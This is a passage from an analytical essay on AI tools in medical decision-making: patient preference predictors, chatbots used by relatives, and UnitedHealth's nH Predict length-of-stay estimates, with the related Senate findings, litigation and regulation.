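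Relatives are under more pressure when the hospital disagrees with them. Prince and colleagues suggest that a personalized predictor could help in disputes over whether further treatment is futile, partly because families often want to prolong life out of guilt, religious belief or unrealistic hope. Relatives in such a dispute would have reason to ask who built the predictor and who pays for the patient's care. Refolo and colleagues summarise the views of experienced surrogates, some of whom feared that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment, or that the software would be biased against minorities. A prediction first produced during a dispute will look like a way to overrule the family, even if it is correct. Relatives would find it harder to dismiss one that the patient made and approved years earlier.

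### Advice, tie-breaker or default

Rid and Wendler considered three roles for a predictor. It could be an aid to discussion between the surrogate and the doctors, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Later writers proposed giving an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

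A rough calculation shows how much depends on the role. Suppose a relative is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70%, that each decision is a yes or no, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 decisions, the results would be:

| | Decisions | Predictor right | Relative right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 572 | 476 (83%) | 476 (83%) |
| They disagree | 428 | 224 (52%) | 204 (48%) |

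A hospital that always followed the predictor would get 700 decisions right instead of 680, but it would have to overrule the family 428 times and would be wrong in almost half of those cases. That is far too small a gain to justify overruling so many families, and a strong default in the predictor's favour would have nearly the same effect. The predictor would have to be much more accurate than relatives before it made sense to put the burden of proof on grieving relatives.

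The same predictor is more useful as advice. When it agrees with the daughter, the chance that she is right rises from 68% to 83%, which might reasonably comfort her. When it disagrees, she learns that the question is close to a toss-up and that it's worth phoning her aunt. But the 83% assumes that their mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. If both the daughter and the model assume that old people refuse machines, they will both be wrong about those who want them, and the chance that she is right when they agree will be lower than 83%.

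The predictor would help most as a tie-breaker. If Mrs Adler's son and daughter are equally good judges and disagree, their opinions cancel out, and a predictor that is right 70% of the time is much better than a coin toss. Its accuracy could be lower in cases that divide a family, since these may be harder than average. Letting software settle an argument between siblings also seems grim, but somebody has to settle it, and in practice that may be whichever sibling is more insistent or lives nearer.

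A weak default may be less of a compromise than it looks, because the daughter can always object but may not do so. In Tennessee, oncologists stopped only about a tenth of the palliative care referrals that went ahead automatically, and they had medical training and were not grieving. A daughter who has slept four hours in a hospital chair may think it safest to say nothing, particularly if objecting means telling a doctor that she knows better than the computer.

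Surrogates seem to want advice. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea, but with the condition in the paper's subtitle, "I Should Decide How They Are Used". The other five opposed it, arguing that decisions should follow the patient's best interests. The group is small, and people who volunteer to talk about a past decision may have coped better than others. Still, their position agrees with the calculation. A hospital could ask the daughter what she thinks her mother would want and why, write that down, and only then offer the prediction. As with the doctors who answered before reading the AI's analysis, the hospital could then see how the prediction changed her answer.

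### Chatbots for worried relatives

Preference predictors are still experimental, but relatives can already use chatbots. In Yamamoto's survey, 13 of the 60 relatives had looked for information on the internet while deciding. The survey took place in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so the number who would turn to a chatbot today is probably much higher. Many of the relatives wanted a prognosis and an explanation of the treatment, and chatbots answer such questions fluently.

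Laypeople may not get good answers from a language model that does well on medical tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford showed this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use.

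| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one, because the conversations didn't make good use of the chatbots' knowledge. Participants often left out important details, sometimes because they didn't know the details mattered. The chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants couldn't reliably pick out the good ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

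The participants weren't ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, which would address much of the problem. The trial also tested decisions about where to seek care, not about a relative in intensive care. But the daughter's position is in some ways harder, because she is describing someone else's illness from what she remembers of a conversation in a corridor. If she types that her mother has pneumonia and is on a ventilator, but doesn't mention the kidneys, she may get an encouraging account of pneumonia that has little to do with her mother's condition.

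A hospital could avoid this problem by using its own records. A doctor might write a few lines for the family each evening, and a language model could turn them into plain English. The doctor knows about the kidneys, so the update would include them. But the model can easily soften "She may not survive this" to "she is facing a difficult time", which is easier to read but gives no useful medical information to a relative who has to decide about dialysis tomorrow. The Boston oncologists in the last section kept most of the content of their AI drafts, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a tired doctor will restore the original warning.

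Comparing the daughter's prediction of what will happen to her mother with the doctor's would test such updates better than measuring relatives' satisfaction. If the updates brought the two predictions closer together, they would help her with substituted judgment, because she needs to know what the choice is to work out what her mother would choose.

Doctors also have to respond when a relative arrives with a chatbot's answer. It would be a mistake to dismiss the answer, because it may point to a real possibility, or to accept it as a second opinion if the chatbot had only one relative's summary to go on. The Oxford results suggest that the doctor should ask to see the question as well as the answer. The daughter's question will show what she has understood, what she has left out and what she is afraid of, and the doctor can immediately correct any misunderstandings and omissions.

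## Predicted length of stay in nursing home coverage

A predicted length of stay can affect when an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, so a relative cannot ignore it as they could a preference predictor or a chatbot. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than 30 million of them have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to provide the coverage. Shorter stays therefore usually save the insurer money. Skilled nursing facilities are nursing homes that provide daily nursing or rehabilitation, usually after a hospital stay. The average stay in one cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

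UnitedHealth Group owns one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The company naviHealth has managed nursing home care for that insurer's members since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth's prediction software is called nH Predict.

### From an estimate to a notice

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the software uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million, then estimates the patient's care needs, length of stay and discharge date.

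In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court brief with sworn declarations, the company explains what happens next:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home.
2. The coordinator also uses it to help choose the dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the nursing home.
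3. On each date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can't refuse coverage.
4. The medical director, a physician, decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. The main one is a daily need for skilled care that, in practice, only a nursing home can provide.
5. If the physician decides against her, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. If she appeals, she also gets a detailed explanation.

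The estimate can influence this process even if the physician never sees it, because it helps determine when and how often anyone asks whether coverage should end. Suppose Mrs Adler recovers enough to move to a nursing home, and 30% of physicians would end her coverage. If one physician reviews her case in the third week, she has a 30% chance of losing coverage. If three physicians review it independently that week, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The extra reviews more than double her risk, even if every physician judges her case individually and conscientiously.

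The estimate may also reflect insurers' past decisions. Some of the patients in the database presumably left their nursing homes because their insurers stopped paying. If so, their stays show how long insurers were willing to pay as well as how long people took to recover.

### Targets for staying close to the estimate

The strongest evidence that the estimate affected coverage comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT. They reported that naviHealth's 2023 target for case managers was to keep stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected, or about four hours for an estimate of 16.6 days. If the company measured the average across a manager's patients, the manager could still give one patient an extra week, but would have to make up for it with shorter stays for others.

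STAT (2023) also obtained internal messages from 2021 in which employees complained that senior staff were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients involved still needed daily infusions for infections. Former case managers told STAT that they risked missing their targets if they disagreed with the estimate and tried to extend a stay. The messages are stronger evidence than the former case managers' accounts because staff wrote them at the time, but neither shows how often this happened.

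A coordinator with such a target can follow the estimate without believing it, just as a nurse can give in to a superior who cites an alert the nurse doesn't believe.

One case suggests that the estimate was also part of a physician's reasoning. Ross and Herman examined the records of a nursing home patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm had estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, and a single case can't establish a general practice.

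### What the Senate figures show

The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Its figures cover prior authorization, the insurer's approval before a patient is admitted, so they don't show how often insurers ended stays already under way. The table gives UnitedHealthcare's denial rates.

| Type of facility requested | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
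| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 22.7% |

Despite the ninefold rise for skilled nursing facilities, nH Predict can't explain the whole increase in denials. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool for the other two types of facility, which account for about 40% of the additional denials between 2019 and 2022. Humana had also worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%. CVS's rate was higher than UnitedHealthcare's throughout, at 19.7% in 2022. A change in UnitedHealthcare's general policy would fit these figures at least as well as an effect of the algorithm.

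The documents give more direct evidence of the tool's role. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions. But the company acknowledged in a 2026 declaration that, from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. The company says the physicians never relied on the report to deny care, but if they read it before deciding, they may have anchored on it without knowing.

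Software can increase denials even when people still make them, as another UnitedHealthcare tool shows. In early 2021 the company tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to committee minutes, reviews became faster and denials more frequent because the new process found evidence against coverage that the original reviews had missed. Some of the extra denials may have been correct, but the minutes don't establish whether this explanation is right or whether reviewers were deferring to the software, which could also have made reviews faster and denials more frequent.

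### The company's reply and how to test it

A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News in 2023 that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions and that its predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". He said it was meant to help patients and nursing homes plan for discharge. This is a sensible use, since a family that learns in the first week that their mother will probably come home in the third has time to install a handrail. Shorter stays aren't necessarily worse. Some research has found that Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than those in traditional Medicare but did as well or better.

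Even if only physicians deny coverage, as UnitedHealth claims, the estimated length of stay could still affect their decisions. Stronger evidence of this would be coverage ending close to the predicted date even when the patient's own doctors wanted her to stay. Showing that coverage often ended close to that date wouldn't be enough, because that would also happen if the predictions were accurate.

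The best test would hide the estimate from coordinators and medical directors for a random half of patients. If the estimate serves only to plan discharges, coverage should end at about the same time in both groups. An easier test would compare denials before and after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running reports for admission requests. A sudden drop in denials for skilled nursing facilities would suggest that the reports had contributed to them, especially if denials for the other facilities didn't change. The Senate figures end in 2022, but the company should have the later ones.

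### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, because the insurer had promised in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

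The company wanted to limit the evidence it had to disclose. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled against it on most points. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions
- the performance reviews, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors
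- the savings it expected in post-acute care from buying naviHealth
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims, and oversight of nH Predict by its internal AI Review Board

UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. This argument is weak because coordinators help decide which cases reach a physician and when. The judge did not require the company to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. That probably matters less than it seems, because the estimates, review dates and decisions for a large sample of patients would be enough to study the tool's influence. UnitedHealth says it had already offered records for a random sample of members and that the plaintiffs never replied.

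The magistrate judge explicitly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Her order also mentions that UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, but this comes from the Senate report and is not a finding about what caused the increase.

In May 2026 the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents and reset the dates for seeking class certification, which would allow the families to sue on behalf of other members. In August the company asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would change a price approved by a regulator. On 17 August the families objected, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The court has not yet ruled on whether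 the company broke its contracts.

The contract claim mainly concerns who made the decisions. UnitedHealth could therefore win even if its physicians anchored on the estimate of 16.6 days, because they would still have made the decisions themselves.

### What families did and paid

When coverage ends, a family can take the patient home, pay the nursing home themselves or appeal, and many have to choose within a couple of days. Walter stayed and appealed. STAT reported that she used up her savings and enrolled in Medicaid while she fought the denial. More than a year later, far too late to help her decide whether to stay, a judge ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of care.

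Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. According to the complaint, his family appealed unsuccessfully after UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died. No court has tested these allegations. Even if the family is right about the denial, UnitedHealth would probably not have owed all of this, because Medicare normally covers at most 100 days of such care and charges patients part of the cost after day 20.

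The estate of Frank Chester Perry claims that UnitedHealth refused to approve his stay in a rehabilitation facility, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth's records show that the request was approved. In another case, UnitedHealthcare did not answer detailed questions from KFF Health News about why it had cut short Judith Sullivan's nursing home coverage over her medical team's objections, so the public can't tell what part the estimated length of stay played.

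### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because more than nine in ten appealed denials are overturned. But this figure covers only the denials that people appealed. The subcommittee cites research by the health policy organisation KFF showing that Medicare Advantage members appeal only a small share of prior authorization denials, and that insurers reverse most of those. The error rate for all denials also depends on the rest:

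error rate = (share appealed × error rate among appealed) + (share not appealed × error rate among the rest)

Suppose members appeal 10% of denials and 90% of those turn out to be wrong. Then at least 9% of all denials were wrong. If all the denials that weren't appealed were correct, the overall error rate is 9%, and if they were all wrong, it is 99%. The appeals alone aren't enough to determine where in that range the true rate lies.

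A random sample can. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, and found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules. An error rate of 13% is compatible with a 90% reversal rate:

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
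| Not appealed | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, families are good at recognising which denials are worth appealing. But wrong denials could also be less likely to be appealed, because a confused patient with no relatives nearby may be the least able to do so. The review behind the 13% covered many insurers and all kinds of care, and didn't examine decisions to end a nursing home stay, so the figure isn't an error rate for nH Predict.

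The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove that the original denial was right or wrong on the information available at the time. If the denial was reversed, the nursing home may have sent better records for the appeal, or the patient may have got worse.

Insurers can also lower their reversal rate without making fewer mistakes. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, which would help those patients. But if the company took extra care only with people likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall while everyone else faced the same risk of a wrong denial. Regulators should therefore have independent physicians review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

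### Rules about individual review

Under federal rules that took effect in 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer can refuse nursing home care only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care in that setting. In a February 2024 memo, the agency that runs Medicare said that AI may help predict a patient's length of stay, but that insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's individual circumstances. A physician or other suitable health professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

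These rules limit the grounds for ending coverage as well as specifying who signs the decision. If a patient still needs daily skilled nursing, the insurer can't lawfully end her coverage just because similar patients went home on day 17. But the rules are much weaker in borderline cases. A physician who has seen the estimate may judge that Mrs Adler no longer needs daily therapy, and then write an explanation specific to her case. The subcommittee criticises the memo for not explaining how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing that judgment.

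California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit about software. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool must not rely solely on group data or replace a provider's decision-making, and regulators may inspect it.

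SB 1120's ban on relying "solely" on group data may not cover nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with a group, but it starts from her own diagnosis and physical function, so an insurer could argue that it uses both kinds of data. The law would also probably not have protected the Lokken family if they had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. SB 1120 mainly helps people with other, state-regulated insurance.

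Neither set of rules directly addresses staff targets or review dates, but an estimate can affect coverage through both before a physician is involved. Individual review, like the human oversight the EU AI Act requires, protects patients only if the reviewer is really free to disagree. A coordinator whose performance review depends on the estimate needs protection as much as a nurse who wants to override an alert.

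The subcommittee recommends that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that their internal committees write rules to keep these tools from influencing human reviewers. Medicare's regulators had already declined to require insurers to report which AI tools they used in each decision, because they thought the extra work would outweigh the benefit. A simpler rule would prohibit targets tied to a predicted length of stay and keep the estimate out of the file that the medical director reads. Coordinators could still use the estimate to prepare for the patient's return home, for example by arranging a handrail.
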